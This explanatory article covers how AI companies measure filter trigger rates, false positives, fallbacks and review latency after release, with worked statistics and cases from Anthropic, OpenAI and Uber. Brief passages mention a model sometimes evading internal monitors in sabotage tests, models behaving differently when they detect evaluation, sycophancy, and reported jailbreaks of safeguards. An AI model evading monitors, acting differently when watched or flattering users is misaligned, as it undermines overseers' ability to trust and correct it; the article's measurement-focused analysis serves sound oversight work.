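# Operational Metrics for Monitoring Generative AI Systems After Release

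## What is monitored once a generative AI system is in use?

Generative AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce text, images, code or actions in response to a request. Companies test these systems before release and keep measuring them once the public has access. The figures they collect from live use are called operational metrics, and they use them to adjust their safeguards. These metrics also matter to people outside a company because they are part of the record of whether it looked for harm and what it did about any it found.

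Many of these figures concern *filters*, which are automated checks (usually smaller AI classifiers) that screen requests or outputs and can block, reroute or flag them. The *trigger rate* is the share of messages, sessions or users on which a filter fires. The *false positive rate* is the share of all acceptable cases that the filter wrongly flags. *Review latency* is the time from a flag to a human decision, or to the action that follows. These are the three main figures in safety monitoring, but monitoring is much broader. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as any measurement made after a system is at least partly in operation.

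### Why tests before release are not enough

Tests take place under controlled conditions, and real use is more varied than any test set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a main safety test built from difficult conversations in which the company's existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It also ran the test on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in the product. These scores are useful for comparing models, but converting them into an expected number of bad answers per day requires knowing how often comparable conversations occur, which can be learned only from live traffic.

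The same model can also respond differently to the same input. Suppose a certain prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 runs. A tester who tries it ten times has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If users then send it a million times, they will receive about a hundred.

Users change their behavior in response to a system's filters, while a test set stays as its makers wrote it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes sophisticated misusers who make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Ordinary users adapt too, sometimes on the company's own advice. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* suggests editing a blocked message before trying again. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and Rao and colleagues note the resulting suspicion that such models behave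 differently in tests and in deployment.

Tests have one large advantage over monitoring. The people who build a test know which prompts are violating because they chose them. Live messages arrive without labels, and correct labels, if anyone produces them, tend to be late and expensive. Most of the difficulties with operational metrics come from this labeling problem.

### The path of one request

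Suppose a nursing student asks one of Anthropic's Fable models, the company's most capable line open to the general public, how a certain virus enters human cells. Classifiers in the *input filter* first check the question and everything else the model is about to read, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text the student never typed can trigger a block. Operators can measure the trigger rate on inputs at this step, along with the number of requests checked, which is the denominator for many later metrics. Many filters produce a score and trigger when it exceeds a *threshold* that someone has to choose. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform describes similar real-time checks on both prompts and answers.

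The *model* then either answers or declines. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and these refusals should be counted in a separate refusal rate, not as filter events. The refusal rate still affects the filter figures, because a model that refuses more leaves less for the next filter to catch.

The *output filter* examines the answer. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier picks out content that touches on one of these subjects, and a second, specially trained model then sorts the response by type of risk and blocks the high-risk ones. Each tier has its own trigger rate. The first tier's rate mostly measures how often people talk about subjects like viruses or malware, and it can be many times the second's, so a trigger rate is hard to interpret without knowing which tier it describes. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers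 on the model's activations, the numerical states inside the network as it composes an answer. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. Operators can measure the share of answers paused and the share of pauses that end in a block.

When a filter fires, the system may *block* the request or use a *fallback*, sending the request to a less capable model. The student's question would probably go to Claude Opus 5, with a notice on the screen. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, with no fallback. This step yields two metrics, the block rate and the fallback rate, and companies often report changes in them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its testing. Because that figure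 is relative, it could describe a fall from 20 percent of biology questions to 3 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.3 percent.

The trigger rate per message understates what users lose, because the conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback until the user switches back. A single trigger can therefore affect twenty later messages. But the original question also remains in the conversation, so a user who switches back may set off the same filter again, and these repeat triggers inflate the rate.

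These events can be counted only if they reach a *log*, and logs have gaps. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that looks for AI agents acting outside their users' instructions, but it doesn't cover one of the company's programming interfaces. Some requests through another interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot join them into one history. The figure to ask for at this step is coverage, the share of traffic that the monitoring reaches.

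Some logged cases pass into a *review queue*. At OpenAI, accounts that cross defined risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to manual review. At Microsoft, authorised employees may assess flagged content and confirm or correct the classification. Operators can measure the length of the queue, the share of flags that reach a person, and the review latency. They can also measure the share of flags that reviewers overrule, which provides data for judging the filter. The unit may have changed from messages to accounts by this stage, in which case these rates are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

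Companies can count how often a *human decision* leads to closer monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to certain capabilities, suspension or a ban. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Banned users can *appeal*, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. In those six months, Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals and fewer than four for every thousand bans. Neither ratio is a filter's false positive rate, because some bans have nothing to do with content, such as those for opening an account from an unsupported country, and some wrongly banned users may never appeal.

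### Four outcomes of a filter

A filter can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The counts below are invented and cover one million messages, 1,000 of which violate the rules.

| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 (rightly flagged) | 4,100 (wrongly flagged) | 5,000 |
| **Passed** | 100 (wrongly passed) | 994,900 (rightly passed) | 995,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

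The 4,100 wrongly flagged messages are *false positives*, cases that the filter flags although they lie outside what it is meant to catch. The 100 wrongly passed ones are *false negatives*. The trigger rate is 5,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.5 percent. Four other measures follow from the same table:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged: 900 / 5,000 = 18 percent.
- *Recall* is the share of all violating cases that the filter catches: 900 / 1,000 = 90 percent.
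- The *false positive rate* is the share of all acceptable cases that the filter wrongly flags: 4,100 / 999,000 = 0.41 percent.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all traffic that is violating, whether or not the filter caught it: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 percent.

The same filter therefore wrongly flags 0.41 percent of acceptable messages, while 82 percent of the messages it flags are acceptable. Because these rates have different denominators, a company promoting the filter tends to quote the first and a user complaining about it tends to quote the second.

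Precision also depends on how common violating messages are. If they become ten times rarer while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the filter catches 90 of them and still flags about 4,100 acceptable messages, so precision falls from 18 percent to roughly 2 percent.

In practice, a company's log contains only the figures in the table's right-hand column, 5,000 messages flagged and 995,000 passed. To learn how many of the 5,000 were flagged correctly, someone has to read them or a sample of them. The 100 misses are harder to find because they are scattered among the 995,000 messages that passed.

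Which column of the table a message belongs in depends on what the filter is meant to block. Anthropic blocks some very probably harmless biology requests as a precaution, and calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Its August 2026 post counts low-risk requests in the margin as false positives. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Fable 5.1 describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and presents the wider margin on cybersecurity requests as deliberate. On that wording, a harmless request that the company meant to block need not count as a mistake. If 3,000 of the 4,100 wrongly flagged messages in the table lay in such a margin, moving them to the other column would raise precision from 18 to 78 percent with no change in what users experience. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company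 also explains how it treats the margin.

### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

Filters are one part of what a company might monitor. The broadest survey of the rest is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. The team, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium, who criticised the draft. Meanwhile, they expanded the literature review to 87 papers, mainly by following citations. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme.

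The resulting catalogue records what practitioners and researchers discuss, so it cannot establish how common a practice is or how well it works. The paper presents it mainly as a record of problems, including the lack of agreed baselines and thresholds. The catalogue is still useful as a checklist for seeing how much the three headline figures cover.

| Category | Guiding question | What the three headline figures cover |
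|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The filters, but not the correctness of answers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Nothing |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | The nuisance of wrong blocks |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Misuse that a filter detects |
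| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Detected breaches of usage rules, and the speed of the response |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Nothing |

The operational category covers the service figures that engineers have long kept for ordinary software, such as uptime, response time and error counts. These are easy to confuse with safety figures, partly because both include a "latency". Response latency is how long a user waits for an answer, while review latency is how long it takes a person to review a flag. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its safety deteriorates. For example, if a developer using Anthropic's programming interface has not set up fallbacks, a blocked request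 returns code 200, which means success on the web, and a note on why the model stopped. A dashboard that counts only error codes would therefore show nothing unusual if a faulty filter blocked half the traffic, or if the filter stopped working and let everything through.

Many tools exist for the more demanding kinds of monitoring, but there is little evidence that they work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production. The evidence for generative AI comes mostly from vendors and other non-academic sources.

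Filter figures are most useful for monitoring security and compliance, but even there they count only what the filters detect. Some participants in the NIST workshops said that many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service at all. The model's own actions are a concern as well as misuse by people. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks in tests, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Trigger rates do not include actions that a monitor misses.

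The three figures capture almost nothing about output quality. A filter for biological weapons has no reason to flag a confident but wrong answer about a drug dose. The same is true of sycophancy, a model's tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, which Rao and colleagues list among the problems that have surfaced after release. Effects on users are even harder to capture because they depend on who is reading. One workshop participant observed that the stakes change when the users are children or doctors, and a count of flagged messages does not show who the users are.

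Some large-scale harms spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. A filter checks one message or conversation at a time, so it cannot detect these harms when each message or conversation is acceptable on its own.

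## What does the rate at which filters trigger show?

The trigger rate is easy to calculate because a company's log already contains both counts it requires. But the rate combines flags on violating messages with flags on acceptable ones.

### Where the flags come from

Start with the violating messages. Their share of all traffic is the prevalence, and the filter flags a fraction of them equal to its recall, so correct flags amount to prevalence × recall. The acceptable messages make up the rest of the traffic, 1 − prevalence, and the filter flags a fraction of those equal to its false positive rate. Every flag falls into one group or the other, so:

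trigger rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

For the invented filter in the table of four outcomes, this formula gives 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0041, which is about 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

The company's log supplies only the left-hand side. The right-hand side has three unknown quantities, and many combinations of them give the same total. Here are two invented services, each with a million requests:

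| | Little misuse, imprecise filter | More misuse, precise filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 9,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | about 1,890 |
| **All flags** | **10,890** | **about 10,890** |
| Trigger rate | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.19% |
| Precision | 8% | 83% |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 1,000 |

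The two services look identical on a dashboard that shows only the trigger rate. In the service where misuse is rare, eleven of every twelve flags interrupt someone who meant no harm, so the obvious fix is to make the filter more precise. About five of every six flags are correct in the service where misuse is common, but ten times as many harmful requests get through as in the other service.

The trigger rate is a weighted average of recall and the false positive rate, so it always lies between them. If a filter flags harmful requests more readily than harmless ones, its false positive rate therefore cannot be higher than its trigger rate. Both services can be sure that they wrongly flag no more than 1.09 percent of harmless requests. The trigger rate sets no similar limit on misses, because it would be the same however many of the 989,110 requests that each service passed were harmful.

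The trigger rate is also a poor alarm for a failing filter when misuse is rare. If recall halves at the service with 1,000 harmful requests, the filter catches 450 of them instead of 900, and the trigger rate falls from 1.09 to 1.04 percent. If requests were independent, chance alone would move the count of flags by only about 100, so an engineer could detect the drop if nothing else had changed. But a new corporate customer or a school holiday could easily change the count by as much as the failure did. At the service with 10,000 harmful requests, the same failure would cut the trigger rate to 0.64 percent, which someone would probably notice.

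A company that has measured recall and the false positive rate separately can turn the formula around and solve for prevalence:

prevalence = (trigger rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the service with little misuse, this gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or the correct 0.1 percent (1,000 per million). But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the assumed false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the company believed the rate was 1.05 percent when it was really 1 percent, it would estimate 440 harmful requests per million. If it believed the rate was 0.95 percent, it would estimate 1,560.

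### Messages, sessions and users

A trigger rate also depends on whether the company counts messages, sessions or monthly users. Suppose each message has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the filter, independently of the others. In a session of 50 messages, the probability that all pass is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1 percent, so about 4.9 percent of such sessions contain at least one trigger. A user who has twenty of these sessions in a month sends 1,000 messages and has a 63 percent chance of triggering the filter at least once.

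Longer sessions raise the session rate even if the filter and the kinds of request stay the same. At 200 messages per session, the rate rises from 4.9 percent to 18 percent. This matters for coding agents, which can take many steps in one session.

Real messages aren't independent, though. Triggers can repeat after a fallback, and people tend to stay on a subject, so a security engineer may trigger a filter all afternoon while a novelist never does.

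This clustering can greatly change the session rate. In 1,000 sessions of 50 messages, a message rate of 0.1 percent means 50 triggers. If they all occur in different sessions, 5 percent of sessions are affected. If they come in groups of five, 1 percent are affected, and if they all occur in one session, 0.1 percent are. The same problem arises when converting a session rate into a message rate, so if a company publishes only one of the rates without the distribution of triggers across sessions, readers largely can't determine the other.

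### What can move the rate

If the rate changes while the company is still counting the same thing, the formula implies that at least one of prevalence, recall and the false positive rate has changed. Each can change for several reasons.

| What changed | Effect on the trigger rate | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Users: new customers, new products, longer sessions | Up or down | An unchanged filter shows the same movement, spread over many accounts |
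| Attacks | Up if the filter catches them, little change or a fall if attackers get around it | Flags cluster in a few accounts or in near-identical requests, but successful evasion leaves no flags |
| Threshold | Up when the company lowers it, down when it raises it | Applying both thresholds to the same stored scores reproduces the change |
| Filter or its rules | Up or down | Old and new versions disagree about the same messages |
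| Model | Mostly affects the output filter | The same prompts produce different answers under the old and new models |
| Counting | Up or down | The unit, the coverage or the definition of a block has changed |

The trigger rate is especially hard to interpret for attacks, because an unsuccessful campaign can produce many flags while a working bypass produces none. If the rate falls after a new defence is introduced, attackers may have given up or found a way around it.

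Engineers need good records to tell these causes apart. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Uber that checks the requests and responses of customer-facing AI agents. It blocks attacks and can also block harmless requests outside an agent's job, such as a medical question put to a ride-booking assistant. For every interaction, the system records the decision, the agent, whether it checked a request or a response, and the version of the rules in force. Engineers can use the version to see whether a jump in the trigger rate began when the rules changed.

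The timing of a change in the trigger rate is weak evidence of its cause, because a product launch can bring a new filter and new users on the same day. A company can estimate the effect of each with a *shadow run*, in which it runs a filter on live traffic to see what it would flag, without letting it affect users. Suppose the old filter flagged 1.0 percent of messages last week and its replacement flags 1.6 percent this week. If the old filter, running in shadow, would have flagged 1.1 percent of this week's messages, then the change in traffic accounts for about 0.1 percentage points of the increase and the new filter for about 0.5. The split is approximate because people often rephrase and try again after a block, so this week's traffic includes retries that might not have happened under the old filter.

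Fixed test sets offer another check. If a filter's results on a fixed set stay the same while its live trigger rate rises, the cause is probably a change in the traffic or in how triggers are counted. Uber tests each proposed rule change on three pools, one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and one of examples sampled from production. It keeps the examples that prompted a change out of the pools used to judge it, so that the new rules can't pass just by fitting cases their makers had already seen.

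Counting length rejections as safety blocks can cause a large error in a filter's trigger rate. Uber's system rejects prompts that exceed a length limit before the filter model reads them, and these prompts make up 2.1 percent of production traffic. Pal and colleagues put the rate at which the filter wrongly blocks permitted requests below 1 percent. A dashboard that combined length rejections with safety blocks could therefore include more length rejections than wrongful blocks. Uber tracks length rejections separately.

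### Why a block rate is not an error rate

A company that has found the cause of a change still doesn't know whether the additional flags are correct. Pal and colleagues warn that allow and block rates "are not themselves estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates". Disagreements between a shadow filter and the active one don't measure error rates either. They are good places to look for mistakes, but the active filter may be wrong, and two filters that agree may share an error. Estimating error rates requires labelled examples, and the usual first step is to audit a sample of flags.

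An experiment in the same paper shows that a filter's false positive rate can change while its trigger rate stays the same. The researchers tested their filter on messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, such as a normal booking followed by an instruction to send data elsewhere. The filter blocked 92.2 percent of them. For the same set of filter decisions, the false positive rate across the whole test was 3.6 percent when the researchers labelled these messages as ones it should block, and 17.1 percent when they labelled them as ones it should allow because each contained a legitimate request.

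Block rates are also misleading for comparing products. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's system in production wrongly blocks at most 1 percent of permitted requests and wrongly allows at most 2 percent of forbidden ones. A filter with error rates at those limits would block 2.0 percent of traffic on an agent for which 1 percent of requests are forbidden, and 10.7 percent on an agent for which 10 percent are forbidden. The filter is equally good on both agents, and the block rates differ only because the users ask for different things.

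### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Over three months, Anthropic published several figures for how often filters triggered on Claude Fable 5. They are hard to combine into a single series because the units and filter rules changed.

When Anthropic released the model on 9 June, its filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means large-scale attempts to extract the model's abilities in order to train a competitor. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that according to "early data" more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback.

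These are two ways of stating how often users met the safeguards. The figure shows that most sessions in the data ran entirely on Fable 5. But it appeared on launch day, so the data must have come largely or wholly from use before the public had access, and the first large wave of ordinary users could have behaved differently. The average could also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 2 percent of sessions were about biology and 95 percent of those fell back, while 3 percent of all other sessions did. The overall rate would be 4.8 percent, which is within Anthropic's figure, yet the model would be nearly useless to biologists. This is plausible because Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back.

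The 5 percent figure also doesn't show how much misuse got through. Anthropic relied on tests to assess that. An external bug bounty, in which people tried to break the safeguards, found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. These results give some indication of how hard the filters are to defeat, but they don't measure how often people defeated them in use.

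#### The safety margin

Some of the wrong flags were deliberate, because they fell within the safety margin that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic explains that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The wider margin interrupts harmless users more often, but it misses fewer harmful requests and gives some protection against small bypasses.

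Another Anthropic post sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. The filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and, for now, high-risk work that professionals also do legitimately, such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Much of the margin consists of the third category, low-risk work that could help attackers or defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. The fourth category is ordinary work such as debugging, which the filters aren't meant to block. The under-5-percent figure combines flags from all four categories, so a blocked request for ransomware counts the same as a blocked debugging request.

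The formula shows why users notice a wider margin so readily. In the earlier service with 1,000 harmful requests in a million, suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 90 to 95 percent and the false positive rate from 1 to 2 percent. The filter then catches 50 more harmful requests and flags 9,990 more harmless ones. The trigger rate nearly doubles, with about 200 additional mistakes for every additional catch. That ratio may still be reasonable for a filter against biological weapons, but it would be absurd for one against spam. The trigger rate doesn't help with that judgement, because it could have nearly doubled without any additional catches.

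#### The stricter filter of 30 June

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

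The 99 percent figure measures recall for only one known technique. It is good evidence that Anthropic fixed that bypass, but it gives little idea of how the filter would perform against a method nobody had reported. Anthropic argued that the original bypass was minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work within the safety margin, which several less capable models could also do. If so, the miss did little harm, but the trigger rate could not have revealed it, since a successful bypass produces no flag.

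Even if Anthropic had published the trigger rates for both June and July, the difference between them would have been hard to interpret. The filter became stricter, but other things changed too. Anthropic invited security researchers to find and submit jailbreaks for Fable 5, which would tend to add deliberate attacks to the traffic. It also planned to charge subscribers usage credits for the model after 7 July, which could change who used it and for what.

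#### The August cut in biology fallbacks

Anthropic achieved the 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks by rewriting the rules on which it trains the filter. The company had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked". If that was still true just before the August update, and if the test traffic resembled real use, roughly 15 percent of biology queries would still have fallen back after the update. Anthropic still meant to block requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, among others.

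*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported the 85 percent as a cut across the company's products, without saying that it came from testing. Live rates could not have fallen everywhere at once, because the new filter reached Anthropic's own apps first, with cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to follow. Constantin also collected user complaints, including sessions that stopped during harmless tasks and a joke that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Such complaints show that false positives happened, but not how common they were.

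A fall in the number of flags does not show whether a filter misses more misuse. An 85 percent cut would reduce the flags on the service with little misuse from 10,890 to about 1,630. If the new rules removed only harmless flags, the filter would still catch 900 harmful requests. If they removed harmful and harmless flags in equal proportion, it would catch 135 and miss 865. Anthropic said it had verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which suggests the better outcome, but it gave no figure for recall before or after the change.

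#### The September cut in cybersecurity interventions

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with revised cybersecurity filters. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Kelly quotes Anthropic's claim that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, "can expect an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* applies the 60 percent to "some users" and also reports an 85 percent cut for medical and biology questions. The 85 percent figure probably refers to August's improvement rather than a new one, because Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

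In June, Anthropic reported the share of sessions with any trigger, but in September it switched to the average number of interventions per session. The average can fall while the share stays the same. If four of 100 coding sessions have one intervention each and another has sixteen, the total is twenty. If the worst session then drops from sixteen to four, the total falls to eight and the average falls by 60 percent, but the share of sessions with any trigger is still 5 percent.

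A count of interventions includes correct ones as well as errors. Kelly elsewhere describes the change as 60 percent fewer false positives, which would follow only if correct and incorrect interventions had fallen by the same proportion. Anthropic also changed what it wanted to block. Fable 5.1 allows anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be at work. Some of the drop in interventions may therefore reflect a more permissive rule rather than a more accurate filter.

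A comparison in Fable 5.1's system card is better evidence that the filter's accuracy improved. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, though more than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic tested each filter on the same sessions, so a change in users or attacks cannot explain the difference. The result depends on how the language model classified sessions, and on people using Fable 5.1 in roughly the same way as the older models.

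Later trigger rates will be even harder to compare with the June rate. Anthropic's current help page for the Fable models lists some work on building advanced language models among the subjects that trigger a fallback, a category the launch announcement did not include. Flagged biology requests also now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users may lose less from each fallback even if the rate stays the same.

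The system card reports that Fable 5.1's filters "fully saturate" a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the test can no longer show improvement. This supports the view that Anthropic reduced interventions without lowering recall on the kinds of misuse it anticipated. Recall could still be lower in live use, because attackers choose their requests after seeing what the filters block. Estimating how much misuse the filters miss requires searching the traffic that no filter flagged.

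## How can false positives be measured in live traffic?

To count false positives, a company must first decide what makes a flag false. It can call a flag false when its written policy doesn't cover the request, or when answering the request would have harmed nobody. If the company deliberately blocks a harmless request, the flag is false only under the second definition.

In Fable 5.1's system card, Anthropic uses the policy sense of "false positive", counting only flags on uses the filter "is not intended to block". Suppose a hobbyist wants to check an old game for vulnerabilities and has only the compiled program. Anthropic intends Fable 5.1's filters to block that search, although it accepts that some people have innocuous reasons for searching. Flagging the hobbyist would therefore not count as a false positive, even though it prevented no harm.

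The two kinds of error need different fixes. Engineers can retrain a filter that blocks requests its rules allow. But if the rules themselves prohibit harmless requests, even a perfectly accurate filter will keep blocking them until the company changes the rules or exempts vetted users. Reviewers should therefore record both whether the rules prohibit a flagged request and whether answering it would have done harm. Harm is harder to judge, because reviewers can read the request but usually can't tell what the person meant to do with the answer.

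### From an audit of flags to a false positive rate

The most direct way to find wrong flags is to have people review a random sample of flagged messages. This audit estimates the filter's precision (the share of flags that are correct) but not its false positive rate (the share of acceptable messages that it flags), because the auditors don't see the messages the filter passed, which include nearly all the acceptable ones.

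The trigger rate makes the conversion possible. Wrong flags make up trigger rate × (1 − precision) of all traffic, and acceptable messages make up 1 − prevalence, so:

false positive rate = trigger rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

Suppose a filter flags 1 percent of traffic, and auditors find that 300 of 400 randomly chosen flags are harmless. Precision is then 25 percent, and wrong flags are about 0.75 percent of all traffic. The company doesn't know the prevalence of misuse, but prevalence has little effect on the false positive rate while misuse is rare. If the filter catches every harmful message, prevalence is 0.25 percent and the false positive rate is 0.752 percent. If prevalence is 1 percent, the rate is 0.758 percent.

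Most of the sampling uncertainty comes from the audit, since the log contains every flag. The standard error of a 75 percent share in a sample of 400 is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the share of harmless flags runs from 70.8 to 79.2 percent, and multiplying by the trigger rate gives a false positive rate of roughly 0.71 to 0.79 percent. With 100 audited flags, the interval would be twice as wide.

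Auditing flags is efficient because reviewers read only messages that could be false positives. A random sample of 400 messages from all traffic would contain about three wrong flags, and reviewers would have to read about 160,000 randomly sampled messages to get an equally narrow interval.

The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, and in live traffic they often aren't. If the 400 flags came from 80 sessions with five flags each, and the flags in any one session were either all right or all wrong, the audit would have only 80 independent observations. The interval would widen to between 0.66 and 0.84 percent.

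It also assumes that the reviewers are right. Suppose they misjudge one in ten harmless flags and one in ten harmful ones. If they label 75 percent of flags harmless, the true share is about 81 percent, so the false positive rate is 0.81 percent, outside the original interval. Reading more flags would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct this error.

### Shadow runs

Unlike a live filter, a shadow run produces flags to audit before any users are interrupted. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of an automated check for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. One of the check's rules treats repeated boilerplate as a warning sign. On the first day, that rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources repeated legitimately.

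The same mistake would have recurred every day once the check was active. The developers fixed it that day by changing the rule to distinguish repeated ratings from repeated descriptive sentences. They then ran the check in shadow mode for another 26 days, and it raised no flags.

The 26 days without a misfire are limited evidence that the check rarely misfires, because a check with an 11 percent chance of misfiring on any given day would have a clean run that long about one time in twenty. The developers also tested the revised rule offline and found no false positives in four harmless cases, but a check that wrongly flagged half of all harmless cases would pass that test about one time in sixteen. The shadow run was most useful for finding a systematic error, which showed up at once because it affected so many sources.

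### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented production figures come from two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains on synthetic examples. Its researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and a language model generates the examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described its successor.

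| System | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 2025 improved version for the same dangers | About 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points | Rise in refusals across 5,000 conversations |
| "Last generation" system in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Share of production queries refused |
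| 2026 production system | 0.05% | Share of production queries flagged in a shadow run |

The prototype filter, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused so much because its designers prioritized resisting attacks. A model with this filter would have been of little use to the public. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and improved the training data.

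The 0.38-point rise amounts to 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations. It is the difference between Claude's refusal rates with and without the filters, so it leaves out harmless requests that the model would have refused anyway. Sharma and colleagues call it a rise in refusals in one place and a rise in false positives in another, but the two are the same only if every additional refusal was wrong. That is a reasonable approximation for chemical weapons, which few people ask about, and any error in it overstates the filters' mistakes.

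Anthropic reported on its website that the rise was not statistically significant, so the filters may have had no effect on refusals. The true rise could also have been somewhat larger than 0.38 points.

The 2026 system works in two stages. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and takes little compute, screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5 percent of it. A larger classifier then examines the escalated exchanges, and the system combines both scores. In a shadow run on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, so the second stage cleared more than 99 percent of the escalated exchanges. Escalation uses computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so the designers could tolerate many false alarms from the probe.

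The 0.05 percent is a trigger rate, because it counts flags on all queries, including harmful ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the paper, presents it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". This wording probably overstates the false positive rate, which is lower than the trigger rate for any filter that works at all. But the figure does not indicate the filter's precision.

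The same summary reports an 87 percent drop from the original system, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the rise in refusals per conversation for a filter on chemical weapons, and the second is the share of queries flagged by a filter with a broader scope. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison lists the last-generation system at 0.073 percent, which would make the drop about a third. That comparison is also imperfect, because the two systems guarded different Claude models. The false positive rate may well have fallen since 2025, but the published figures aren't enough to determine by how much.

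### Benign test sets

Every prompt in a benign test set is harmless, so every flag is an error and needs no review. The share of prompts flagged is the false positive rate for that set. This rate is hard to apply to live traffic, which contains a different mix of requests.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073 percent of queries and the other 0.038 percent. Systems with the same refusal rate on a test set can therefore differ almost twofold in production, although here the difference may partly reflect the models they guarded.

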